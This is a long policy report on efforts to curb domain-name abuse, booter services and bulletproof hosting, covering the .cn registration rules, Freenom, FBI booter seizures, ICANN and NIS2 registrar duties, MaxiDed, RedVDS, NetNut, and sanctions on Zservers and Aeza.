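Star Blizzard could spread its purchases over several registrars because there are more than 2,000 accredited ones to choose from. Between 2009 and 2023, China's registry, Meta and several police forces tried to make domain names harder to get or keep. The registry demanded identity documents from buyers. Meta sued Freenom, which gave domain names away. Police seized the websites of businesses that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic. Each intervention had a large effect on its immediate target, but total abuse either stayed the same or recovered within weeks.

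### Identity documents for .cn names

In 2007 and 2008 CNNIC, the registry for China's .cn domain, sold names for one yuan (about 15 US cents) and asked for little documentation. Spammers bought so many that networks outside China began to block emails containing .cn links, according to Spamhaus (2009). From 14 December 2009, buyers had to submit a paper application with documents such as company credentials and a stamped seal. CNNIC also restricted purchases by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan (about $10).

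*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) studied how spammers reacted to such intervention. It draws on the web addresses advertised in three streams of spam from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010, along with a widely used blocklist of spammers' domains. It also uses the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000 advertised names to tell when spammers bought each name and when they used it.

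Spammers stopped buying .cn names almost at once. Much of the fall came before CNNIC announced the rule on 11 December, perhaps because some buyers had heard about it. Spammers went on advertising .cn names for another six weeks, probably ones they had already bought, then switched to names under Russia's .ru ending within a single week in late January. They had rarely bought .ru names before December, but from mid-January they were buying about as many as they had once bought under .cn. The total volume of spam did not change.

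Some spammers switched to free web hosting services instead of Russian domains. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* reported that links to these services became 25% more common in spam between 14 and 17 December. But the move to .ru lasted, and eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* cites a later count by the security firm M86 in which a third of the different domains in spam ended in .ru.

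The price and the paperwork changed together, so the case cannot isolate the effect of an identity check. Liu and colleagues emphasise the price because the spammers moved to the next cheapest domain ending. They conclude that local rules would achieve little and that ICANN should set stricter ones worldwide, for example by requiring photo identification.

Liu and colleagues also studied a more selective intervention. In September 2010 the large registrar eNom agreed to act against online pharmacies that LegitScript, a vetting company, identified as illegal. The researchers' data included 14,286 .com names that led to online pharmacies and had been advertised in spam by the end of October, of which eNom had sold 1,223. It disabled 825 of these (67%), and the owners moved another 151 to other registrars. Two-thirds of those 151 belonged to a single pharmacy programme, which transferred them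 all to the same registrar within three days. The researchers suspect that owners rescued only names they had invested in, for instance by getting them ranked in search engines.

Disabling a name takes it away from the spammer, whereas the Chinese rule let spammers use up the names they already had. However, eNom disabled most of the 825 names on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting them. An earlier study of the Storm botnet had found that spammers used a name for less than six days on average, so they had probably already finished with many of these names. eNom had also sold only 9% of the names on the list, and more than half of those sold by other registrars were still active.

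### Freenom stops giving names away

Freenom ran the domain endings of five countries and territories, including .tk for Tokelau and .ml for Mali, and charged nothing to register a name. It kept the right to take back a free name at any time and redirect its visitors to other websites. Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued Freenom in December 2022 and refiled the case in March 2023. Meta alleged trademark infringement and said Freenom kept giving new names to customers it knew were phishing.

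By early 2023 Freenom had stopped accepting registrations. It cited "technical issues" on its website, Krebs on Security (2023) reported in March, but Spamhaus suspected the lawsuit was the real reason.

Interisle measured the effect on Freenom's share of reported phishing domains, which fell from over 60% in November 2022 to under 15% by May 2023, according to a post by Interisle partner Dave Piscitello quoted by Krebs on Security. The post doesn't define the total behind these percentages, but the 60% is probably a share of phishing domains under country-code endings, because the same article says elsewhere that Freenom accounted for well over half of new phishing domains under those endings. Freenom's share could also have fallen because phishing grew elsewhere. Piscitello thought it was too soon to judge the full impact, because some blocklists drop a name after two weeks and others keep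 it forever.

Infrastructure companies object more broadly to such counts. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* (2026) argues that a blocklist entry reflects a domain's reputation and isn't evidence a registrar could act on. CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* defends Interisle, replying that the data are reliable. The dispute matters more for judging a registrar's conduct than for the Freenom case, where the fall was too large to be noise in the lists.

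Phishing as a whole kept growing. Piscitello described how phishers buy hundreds or thousands of names when a registrar discounts a domain ending, then move on once that ending has a bad reputation. Others use free website services that don't require them to own a domain. Meta had seen a similar result after it sued the registrar Namecheap in 2020 and settled in April 2022. In the next quarter, new phishing domains sold by Namecheap fell by more than half, but the overall number of attacks kept rising. Piscitello compared the lawsuits to a referee's count for a dazed boxer, which briefly interrupts the fight.

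### Seizing the websites of attack sellers

Customers of a *booter* pay a few dollars a month to knock a website or a rival gamer offline. The attacks typically last five to ten minutes. A booter sells through its website, so its customers have to find the new address if its domain changes, whereas a phishing gang can replace its domain without telling its victims.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those in business. Namecheap had sold 40 of the names. American companies, including Namecheap and Cloudflare, helped suspend the names and redirect visitors to a police page. American and British police arrested seven people, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 names from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost names in December.

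*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the seizures. The researchers hosted the police page, so they could see who still visited the seized sites. They counted attacks from July 2021 to June 2023 using four sources. Two were Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoys that imitate badly configured servers. Attackers send such servers small requests with the victim's address as the forged sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The third source was the security company Netscout, which collects alerts from its customers' networks. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded how many attacks each claimed to have carried out.

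| Source | Weekly attacks before the December seizures | Weekly attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | about 45,000 | about 25,000 |
| AmpPot | about 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Netscout, attacks over UDP | about 100,000 | about 70,000 |
| Netscout, attacks over TCP | about 300,000 | about 240,000 |
| Booters' own figures | about 55 million | about 45 million |

UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and the forged requests rely on UDP. Every fall was statistically significant except the one in TCP attacks, so the seizures seem to have mainly affected the kind of attack that booters are known for. Vu and colleagues estimate the overall drop at 20–40%.

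The drop in attacks in 2022 lasted about six weeks at most, and by February the Hopscotch count was above its earlier level. Part of the drop may have been seasonal, because attacks also fell significantly around Christmas 2021 in the Hopscotch and Netscout data, although there were no seizures that year. The seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most of the new addresses kept the old name and changed only the ending. All 11 booters seized in May came back, with a median absence of 42 hours. Once they had bought a new name, the nine that had lost their names twice took a median of one hour to get a site working, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned in December. Some booters also seem to have avoided American registrars, which had sold 88% of the names seized in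 December and 69% of those seized in May, though the 13 names seized in May are too few to prove a trend.

The booters that returned drew 80–90% fewer visits at their new sites than at their old ones, even though many operators announced the new address on Telegram and offered extra days to make up for the interruption. Attacks nevertheless recovered, so customers must have gone to other sellers or found other methods. About a quarter of the IP addresses that reached the police page had been used to visit more than one seized booter. New small booters filled most of the gap, whereas after an earlier round of seizures in 2018, large booters had taken over the business of those that disappeared.

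The seizures therefore hurt individual sellers much more than they reduced attacks. The 23 booters that did not return after December are a lasting result, and Vu and colleagues found that users of a large hacking forum had become less likely to describe booters as legal. The timing also helped, since attacks usually rise when teenagers are at home over Christmas. Police repeated the seizures in December 2024 with 27 more booters, and authorities have since seized domains from the bulletproof host Virtualine.

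### What registrars must do now

The worldwide identity rules that Liu and colleagues proposed do not exist. ICANN's contracts cover generic endings such as .com, while the registries for country endings such as .cn or .tk set their own policies. The April 2024 contract amendments, which require prompt action on actionable evidence of abuse, therefore apply only to generic endings.

The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from the GNSO, the body that develops ICANN's policy for generic domain endings, restates what these terms mean. Abuse covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake website) and spam that delivers any of these. Evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar reasonably judge whether someone is using the name for abuse. "Promptly" has no fixed deadline and depends on the circumstances. The definition of abuse doesn't mention selling denial-of-service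 attacks, so the duty may not apply to a booter unless it uses a botnet.

Registrars must also check the owner's details, but generally have 15 days to do so. They check that the details are in the right format and ask the owner to confirm an email address or phone number. The GRU's "Carrie Feehan" could have passed this check with a working mailbox, and attackers have finished using many phishing domains before the 15 days are up. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) therefore wants registrars to finish the check before a domain starts working, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. The registrars agreed in October 2026 to keep discussing the deadline.

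The governments point to research linking early checks with less abuse. INFERMAL, a 2024 study, found 70% fewer malicious registrations where sellers checked customers' details at account opening or before purchase. It warned against basing rules on this result alone, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*. The .cn case suggests another reason for caution. If criminals avoid the registrars that check, those registrars will have fewer malicious names even when the total stays the same.

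NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, goes further and covers country-code domains as well as generic ones. Article 28 requires member states to make registries and sellers of domain names collect accurate and complete registration data, including the owner's name, email address and phone number. These businesses must have and publish procedures for verifying the data, and must answer lawful, justified requests for it within 72 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to put this into national law.

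The last duty responds to a problem that European law helped create. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, registrars began to hide owner details that had been public, according to webhosting.today (2026). Investigators lost a quick way to find other domains with the same owner. Article 28 gives them a way to get the data for a name they already suspect, but it does not bring back the public directory. It also does not specify a verification method or require sellers to finish verification before the name works.

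### Checking a customer's other names

Under the 2024 amendments, a registrar that disables one phishing domain doesn't have to look at the customer's other domains. A customer with many domains, like the RedVDS customers who registered thousands of lookalike domains, may therefore lose them only as fast as others report them.

The GNSO draft of August 2026 would change this. Once a registrar had actionable evidence that a customer had registered a domain for abuse, it would have to investigate associated domains. It could look for domains with the same account, similar names, or shared name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a domain's website. The registrar would have to start promptly and keep records that ICANN could inspect. A hacked domain would not trigger the check, since its owner is a victim.

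Many registrars already do this voluntarily, according to OpenSRS, part of the registrar Tucows. A common minimum would mainly affect those that don't.

An ICANN study published in October 2026 gives an idea of how much such checks could find. Its researchers started with newly registered domains under generic endings, about 4,000 of which appeared on blocklists each day during one week in September 2025. They looked for other domains with the same registrar, the same name servers and a similar name, registered within seconds or hours of the first. They also looked for domains that started working at the same internet address within hours of each other. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reported that they found at least one associated domain for 56.4% of the malicious domains. The researchers used only public data, so a registrar, which can also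 see accounts and payments, might find more.

The draft limits each registrar to its own customers. A buyer who spread a hundred names over ten registrars would lose only the names at registrars that had received evidence. The GAC has suggested that registrars share information with each other. A buyer could also split the names among many accounts at one registrar. The trade publication webhosting.today reports concern that AI tools can now automate registrations across thousands of accounts, which would make a shared account a less useful clue.

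A second ICANN project would address such automation more directly. Large customers buy domains through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software place orders without anyone filling in a form. Under the proposal adopted for discussion in December 2025, new customers would face some "friction" in getting high-volume tools until they had earned the registrar's trust, according to a GNSO motion (2025). This would slow down buyers who need many names quickly and expect to lose the account.

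By August 2026 the group that would write this rule had not met, because the GNSO had decided to address associated domains first. The public had 40 days to comment on the associated domains draft, and a final version would still need approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board. The Business Constituency's *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report on a Policy Development Process* (2025) predicted that enforceable rules would probably take two years or more. The governments want the checks in force before ICANN's next round of new domain endings goes live, which could otherwise give phishers a fresh supply of cheap names.

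### Privacy and wrongful suspension

To find associated domains, a registrar has to compare the personal data of customers nobody has accused. Some members of the drafting group said that obeying local law was not enough protection, because some countries have weak privacy laws. In response, the group wrote that registrars should use only data they can already access in their normal work, and no more than the check requires. In its own assessment, the group rated the privacy risk as low.

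This is a fairly good answer for checks inside one registrar, which already holds the data it needs. It would be weaker if registrars shared customer data, as the GAC suggests.

Identity checks before a name goes live would affect every buyer. CENTR, the association of European country registries, argues that registrars should not treat every owner as a possible criminal. It recommends basing checks on risk and giving owners reasonable time to reply. It also says small registries often lack automated tools and access to official registers. A risk-based system would spare most buyers, but it requires identifying the risky ones before they have done anything wrong.

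Wrongful suspension is the more serious concern. Two domains can share a reseller, a name server or a privacy service without having the same owner. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) points out that the signals in ICANN's study look much like ordinary automation. OSIR has a commercial interest in this argument because it is a registrar that sells to automated customers, but a company that launches twenty product websites in an afternoon would resemble a phisher by those signals.

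Several commenters on the draft asked for a clear separation between investigating a domain and disabling it. Fatima Cambronero argued that a domain's link to an abusive one should justify only an investigation, and that the registrar should need separate evidence of abuse before acting against the linked domain (CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* summarises the comments). The draft is largely consistent with this view. It treats investigation as distinct from any later action and warns registrars not to assume that domains that share a few features have the same owner.

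The draft offers less to an owner whose domain a registrar disables by mistake. ICANN's contracts don't require registrars or registries to offer an appeal after suspending a domain for abuse, and CENTR says the companies see no need for such a duty. At a meeting in May 2026, some members of the drafting group argued that remedies for suspension were outside its task. The Business Constituency (2026), which wants mandatory checks, also wants owners to be able to challenge the outcome. Internet service providers have asked ICANN to count mistakes and reinstatements. CENTR wants owners to have a right to object whenever no public authority took part in the decision, with the details worked out in a separate policy process. In early November 2026, the GNSO's council had not decided whether to start that process.

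## MaxiDed, RedVDS and NetNut: resold servers and addresses

A registrar can see which account bought a group of associated domains, but a hosting company that sells to a reseller may not know who uses its servers. Three such intermediaries sold to criminals on a large scale. MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018, rented out servers from 394 hosting companies. RedVDS, which Microsoft and German authorities disrupted in January 2026, used at least five hosting companies. NetNut, whose domains the FBI seized in July 2026, sold access to household internet connections.

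Resale is normally a legitimate business. Large hosts lease machines in bulk at a discount to resellers, many of which are firms of one or a few people. Criminals use the same arrangement. According to Trend Micro, many bulletproof hosts own no servers and act only as a marketplace. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) calls bulletproof hosts that rent from legitimate companies "agile", and says those that own their networks are easier to recognise because the abuse collects in one place.

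In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017), Alrwais, Liao and colleagues tested how carefully two hosts checked new resellers by applying under an invented name. They had servers within days, for $79 a month from one host and $215 from the other. One host confirmed their phone number by text message, and the other called them, mostly to make a sales pitch. Many cheaper hosts also left abuse complaints to their resellers.

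### MaxiDed's marketplace

MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica, started small. From 2011 it openly advertised that customers could use certain servers for abuse. The Dutch National Police's *MaxiDed take down* mentions spam and denial-of-service attacks among the crimes MaxiDed's customers could commit from rented servers.

Police arrested two men, allegedly the company's owner and administrator, and seized its database. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019), in *Platforms in Everything*, analysed the company's orders, prices and payments from January 2011 to May 2018. The records are unusually good evidence because they agree with data police had been intercepting from the company's customer system for more than two years before the seizure.

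Fourteen outside merchants supplied most of the MaxiDed servers that allowed abuse. A merchant copied offers from the websites of honest hosts and listed them on MaxiDed at a higher price, along with the kinds of abuse the merchant would tolerate. The customer saw only MaxiDed's brand and paid in advance. The merchant then rented the server from the host, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale. If the host shut the server down early, the customer got no refund.

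MaxiDed and the merchants each avoided some of the risk. MaxiDed seldom had to deal with a host that had received complaints, and the merchants did not have to find customers or take their payments. Customers bore most of the loss when service was cut off.

MaxiDed listed twelve categories of permitted use, from file sharing to sending traffic with a forged sender address, as in denial-of-service attacks. The list left out the most serious uses. When one of the researchers asked in a live chat for servers to host malware, spam and botnet control, MaxiDed's staff offered some and said they did not mention such uses publicly.

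Customers got less protection than the word "bulletproof" suggests. One complained that MaxiDed had suspended a server despite knowing its purpose, and MaxiDed demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to restore it. Most customers protected themselves by treating servers as disposable. The median lease was 91 days for servers on which abuse was banned and 31 days for those in the riskiest category. Hosts ended 19% of the riskiest leases early, and those customers lost a median of only six days. In every category, at least three-quarters of the servers ran for the full period the customer had paid for.

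Unlike McColo, which had depended on two upstream providers, MaxiDed's merchants spread their purchases so widely that no host was essential. Fifteen hosts supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but the two largest merchants had only five of those hosts in common. Customers bought only 3,066 of the merchants' 14,931 offers that allowed abuse. If all fifteen hosts had refused to supply them, the merchants could have moved to the hundreds of others they already used.

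### What criminal hosting earns

MaxiDed was much cheaper than researchers had assumed bulletproof hosts to be. Alrwais and colleagues, who bought from several such hosts, put the average price of a virtual private server for botnets at $250 a month. MaxiDed's median monthly price for a virtual server was $35 if abuse was allowed and $25 if not. For a physical machine, the medians were $146 and $95. Customers therefore paid 40–54% extra for permission to abuse a server, and MaxiDed and the merchant shared the difference. The riskiest offers cost more, with a median of $174 across both types of machine.

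MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed pirated files and was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. They rented DepFile's servers through MaxiDed.

| | MaxiDed, 2011–2018 | DepFile, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $12.9 million |
| Recorded costs | $3.1 million | $8.5 million |
| Remainder | $0.28 million | $4.4 million |

The money MaxiDed had left still had to cover staff, offices and equipment, and the database had no figures for those costs. DepFile never paid MaxiDed the roughly $400,000 it owed. If DepFile had paid, MaxiDed would have earned about $680,000 in seven years, still a modest sum for one of the larger companies in its market.

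Noroozian and colleagues conclude that with margins this thin, even slightly higher operating costs might make such a business unsustainable. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this, because MaxiDed's owners kept it open even though it lost about $306,000 in 2017 and $185,000 in the first months of 2018. The researchers suggest that the owners may have valued it more as a source of cheap servers for DepFile than as a business in its own right. If so, higher costs would have closed MaxiDed only once they also threatened DepFile's profits.

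The researchers found few other chokepoints. Two merchants supplied 89% of the offers that allowed abuse and made 70% of the sales, so losing them would have hurt MaxiDed. But nobody outside the company could see that they existed. Shutting down MaxiDed probably did the merchants little lasting harm, since they could list their servers on another marketplace.

The payment service WebMoney could probably have acted earliest. It handled most of MaxiDed's revenue in the first years, before many customers began paying in bitcoin at the end of 2013. MaxiDed advertised on the open web, so WebMoney could have found out what it was processing payments for. The hosts received complaints about single servers and could not have seen the marketplace behind them. The police could have closed MaxiDed sooner, but their long interception provided evidence that a quick cut-off would have lost, as happened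 with McColo.

### Finding resold servers from outside

Alrwais and colleagues looked for a middle way between blocking a host's whole network, which also cuts off honest customers, and blocking single addresses, which a reseller can quickly replace. When a host passes a range of addresses to a reseller, it often records this in the public registers of internet addresses. A security company that knows which ranges belong to a criminal reseller can block only those.

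The researchers trained a program to recognise such blocks by 14 features. These included how old a block was, how many of its addresses were in use and how quickly domain names came and went on it, since criminal customers tend to leave sooner than honest ones. They trained it on blocks that Spamhaus had listed as malicious and blocks belonging to large, mostly reputable hosts. In tests on other blocks from the same collection, it found 98% of the malicious ones, and only 1.5% of its warnings were wrong.

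The program did worse on a harder test. The researchers had spent $1,155 on servers from bulletproof hosts, and the servers' addresses lay in 21 resold blocks. One seller returned their bitcoin because it suspected them of being security researchers. The program flagged only a third of the blocks. It may have been correct to leave some of the others unflagged, because one criminal server does not make a whole block malicious, and one of the 21 blocks belonged to Amazon.

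The researchers then scanned the registers from December 2015 to August 2016 and flagged 39,000 blocks on 3,200 networks. They could not establish how many of these blocks criminals controlled and how many were just badly managed. The program was also slow, needing an average of 130 days to gather enough evidence on blocks that the first scan did not flag. Blocks that hosts withdrew from customers had lasted about 120 days on average, so a reseller that changed blocks often could be gone before the program detected it.

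MaxiDed's merchants stayed out of sight in a simpler way, perhaps without intending to. Most of them bought single servers as ordinary retail customers, which often left no resold block to record. Noroozian and colleagues looked up ten servers at each of 22 reputable hosts that the merchants had used. Address registers listed a customer of the host in only 24% of cases, and never listed MaxiDed. In the remaining cases, any abuse would have counted against the host, whose many honest customers lowered its overall rate of abuse.

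Ordinary blocklists also missed most of the abuse. Spamhaus's domain blocklist contained 696 of the 3,573 domains that MaxiDed's customers used in 2017, and the four other lists with figures for that year each contained 71 or fewer.

Investigators can better follow customers from one host to the next by tracking domain names, because a criminal who loses a server can keep its name. Alrwais and colleagues found 841 names, mostly for control servers, that had moved together through 35 address blocks between 2011 and 2016. A test purchase, which costs a month's rent, also shows directly which host a criminal reseller is using.

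### One copy of Windows on every RedVDS server

RedVDS opened in 2019 and rented out Windows servers for as little as $24 a month. It claimed to be a company under Bahamian law, but Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime* reports that the company was fictitious and that its address belonged to a university building demolished in 2024. RedVDS promised to keep no activity logs. Customers could also wipe and reinstall a server within minutes, which gave them a new internet address.

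In one month, more than 2,600 RedVDS machines sent an average of one million phishing messages a day to Microsoft's customers alone, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft shuts down RedVDS cybercrime subscription service*. Microsoft blocked or flagged most of them. It linked the service to more than 7,300 internet addresses within 30 days, and to about $40 million in reported fraud losses in the United States since March 2025.

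A large part of that sum came from one company. In April 2025 an executive at H2-Pharma, an Alabama pharmaceutical company, asked a German supplier, Cheplapharm, if H2-Pharma could pay it a different way. Attackers who were reading the executive's email replied from a domain with an extra "r" in Cheplapharm's name and gave the details of an American bank account. The executive sent 44 cents as a test, got a confirmation, and then made two payments totaling more than $7.3 million.

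H2-Pharma lost more than twice what MaxiDed earned from all its customers in seven years. Criminals who can steal that much with a $24 server would barely notice if it cost $240. The thin margins that Noroozian and colleagues describe are those of the host, which competes with other sellers. Making criminal hosting more expensive might put some sellers out of business, but it would hardly deter invoice fraud.

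RedVDS kept its prices low partly by saving on software, which made its machines easy to recognize. Its operators set up one virtual machine with a pirated trial copy of Windows Server 2022, and their system automatically copied it for each order without changing its identity. Legitimate cloud companies give each machine a random name, but all the RedVDS machines that Microsoft identified had the same one, whichever host they were on. Outsiders could see the name in the certificate that a Windows machine presents when someone connects to its remote desktop.

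Microsoft's analysts noticed that thousands of attacks came from different machines with the same computer ID, and they traced the ID to the pirated copy. They learned that users of these machines had received receipts from RedVDS. Investigators then subscribed to the service undercover and traced its cryptocurrency payments.

A shared computer name would have been weak evidence by itself. Sophos examined two other Windows computer names found in several criminal operations. In December 2025, 3,645 machines on the internet had one of these names and 7,937 had the other, far too many to assume that a single group was behind them. Microsoft's case was stronger because the receipts and test purchases connected the machines to one seller.

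Microsoft was probably in the best position to act first, because it could see attacks from all the hosts and knew that the copy of Windows was pirated. Each host could see only the machines it had rented out. Even if it noticed their identical names, it would have had little reason to suspend the customer without complaints about the servers or a proper check of who was renting them. RedVDS had been selling openly for more than six years when Microsoft took it to court. Microsoft says it saw the service spread during the last of those years, but does not say when it first noticed the shared ID.

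### Lawsuits, a seized server and notices to hosts

Microsoft announced its action against RedVDS on 14 January 2026. It had sued in the United States because RedVDS's customers had used Microsoft's branding to deceive people and RedVDS's operators had broken the Windows licence terms. H2-Pharma and a homeowners' association, which had both received fraudulent emails, joined the suit. Microsoft used the case to take over redvds.com and redvds.pro, which hosted the shop and the customer portal. Customers could no longer order new servers there, but the servers they had already rented kept running.

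A second suit, in Britain, helped Microsoft learn more about RedVDS's operators and customers. It was Microsoft's first civil claim over cybercrime there, according to the lawyers Walsh, Mercer and Bugg. In Germany, prosecutors in Frankfurt and the state police of Brandenburg seized a server that the central marketplace depended on. A civil court order over a domain would not have given Microsoft the server. Microsoft's account mentions no arrests.

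Hosting companies still had the RedVDS machines and might not have known what they were for. Microsoft asked these hosts to stop the abuse, using partly automated notices that cited the law of each host's country. This removed 95% of the machines in the first week. It worked quickly because Microsoft could use the machines' shared identity to work out which ones to report, so the hosts did not have to uncover the network themselves.

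There seem to be no public reports that RedVDS has reopened. This is weak evidence that the operators gave up, since they could start again under another name with a new copy of Windows. The 95% figure covers only machines Microsoft could recognise, and it does not measure how many attackers moved to other providers or how many phishing messages were sent.

### NetNut and the use of other people's homes

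NetNut ran a residential proxy network, which passes a customer's traffic through devices in private homes. Websites are less likely to block this traffic because it comes from a household's internet address instead of a data centre's. NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq.

On 19 June 2026 three security firms published evidence that much of NetNut's network was Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. Cheap smart TVs and streaming boxes, and some unofficial apps, contained its software. Alarum marketed the software as a way for people to share their bandwidth by consent. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that technical reviews found the apps gave users no clear notice. Before the evidence came out, Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet and said it reserved the right to sue anyone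 who damaged its reputation.

In one week of June, Google counted 316 clusters of malicious activity that used suspected NetNut connections, including some that belonged to espionage groups (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). Many of the attackers may never have heard of NetNut, because other companies sold access to its network under their own brands. An attacker could buy access from a small proxy brand that bought it from NetNut, which routed the traffic through a television in a stranger's home. Anyone tracing the attack would first reach the television's owner, who knew nothing about it.

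A poorly configured proxy can also let its customers reach other devices on the owner's home network. Criminals had built Kimwolf, then the largest botnet for denial-of-service attacks, by infecting devices this way through IPIDEA, a competitor of NetNut. Larger proxy companies took steps to prevent this, but their resellers were much slower to do so, according to Benjamin Brundage, the founder of Synthient, one of the three firms that published the evidence about Popa.

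On 2 July the FBI announced that it had seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google closed the accounts that NetNut used to control its devices, disabled apps that contained the software and updated Android's built-in security service to warn users. Google estimated that NetNut had lost millions of devices. Netnut.com showed a police notice, but the company's main address, netnut.io, stayed online for a time. Some observers thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain. Others replied that the servers controlling the devices mattered more than the public website, and that seizing a domain can take longer in another jurisdiction. Alarum promised to cooperate with the authorities and said it wanted any misuse of its infrastructure investigated.

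Google made its estimate on the day of the announcement, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. IPIDEA's case is a better guide. After Google disrupted IPIDEA's network in January 2026, many customers moved to NetNut, and IPIDEA stayed in business by buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. A proxy company that loses its own botnet can therefore carry on as a reseller, as long as a rival still has devices to offer. Google concluded that it would have to target several connected companies to have a lasting effect. Brundage still expected the seizure to have a big impact, because NetNut had matched IPIDEA in size and price and was very widely used by resellers.

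Alarum could have acted before anyone else by making sure that device owners had agreed to take part and by turning away resellers that did not check their own customers. Unlike the owners of MaxiDed and RedVDS, it had a public stock listing and known executives, so the authorities knew whom to hold responsible. But a stock listing does not mean that anyone has inspected the company's network, and outside researchers documented the link to Popa.

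Google could have closed the accounts used to control the botnet earlier if it had recognised them. Its warnings to Android users do not reach many of the infected TV boxes, because those boxes run unofficial versions of Android that Google's security service does not cover. Large online shops sell most of these boxes. Krebs had warned repeatedly that no-name models often come with proxy software preinstalled, or require it for the pirated films and sports that people buy them to watch. A shop could keep such a model out of homes by no longer selling it, which seizing domains cannot do.

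## Sanctions and seizures against bulletproof hosts, 2025–2026

The authorities knew where to find the executives of NetNut's owner, but many people who run bulletproof hosts live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. American prosecutors can charge them but seldom get them into court. In 2025 the United States and its allies imposed financial sanctions on three Russian hosts, Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Aeza moved its addresses to a new company, and many of Media Land's customers were still using its machines seven months after the sanctions. Sanctions closed an Italian provider within eleven days, but it was an activist collective, not a bulletproof host. In October 2026 the FBI seized the domain of another bulletproof host, Virtualine.

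### How sanctions put pressure on suppliers

A bulletproof host needs carriers to connect it to the internet, companies that lease it blocks of IP addresses, a bank, and a way to take payments. Sanctions make it illegal for many of these suppliers to deal with the host, even if the police cannot reach its owners.

OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, decides who is on the American sanctions list. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* explains the rules as they apply to Aeza. American people and companies may not give money, goods or services to anyone on the list, or accept any from them. They must freeze any property they hold for a listed person and report it to OFAC. The ban also covers transactions that only pass through the United States, such as a payment between two foreign firms that an American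 bank processes. It automatically includes any company at least half owned by listed people, counting their shares together. Three men each owned 33% of Aeza, so the ban would cover a new company with the same owners as soon as it was formed.

OFAC can fine a supplier even if the supplier did not know who its customer was, so American hosts have a reason to ask their resellers whom they sell to. Sanctions also simplify an abuse team's decision, because the team only has to recognise a name instead of judging a complaint.

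The rules are weaker outside the United States. Foreign banks and other companies can themselves be sanctioned for dealing with a listed host, and OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* attaches a "secondary sanctions risk" warning to the entries for Aeza's managers. That risk matters to a European bank with American business, but a Russian carrier with none can largely ignore it.

### Zservers loses 127 servers

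Britain sanctioned Zservers, six of its employees and its British front company, XHOST, on 11 February 2025. The United States joined the action, and Australia followed a day later. Zservers openly advertised itself to criminals as a bulletproof host. Its customers included affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit, who used it to attack British organisations, including non-profits (UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*). The British sanctions freeze the named parties' assets in the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

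Dutch police seized 127 of Zservers' servers in the same week (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The sanctions alone would have left those servers running until a supplier switched them off. The seizure cut customers off immediately and allowed police to examine the machines.

The UK government argued that action against one host can disrupt hundreds or thousands of criminals at once. That is a good reason to target hosts, but the disruption lasts only until customers find another host or the original one rebrands.

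### Aeza moves to a new company

OFAC sanctioned Aeza, a hosting company based in St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025. Aeza served the operators of Meduza and Lumma, two programs that steal passwords and other data from infected computers. The operators' victims included American defence and technology companies. Aeza also hosted the BianLian ransomware group and BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market. OFAC also sanctioned four of Aeza's leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British branch that leased internet addresses to criminals.

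Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's three owners for hosting BlackSprut, but the third was still running the company.

After the sanctions, Aeza rebranded to hide its links to its new infrastructure. It used a British company, Hypercore, to move its internet addresses, according to OFAC, as reported in Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*.

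The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published that November describes how a host can make such a move. The host asks an internet registry for a new autonomous system (AS) number, receives it within two to five business days, and transfers its existing IP address blocks to the new network, so customers can keep their addresses. A company that blocked the old AS number no longer blocks the host, and a supplier that checks the new company's name against the sanctions list finds no match.

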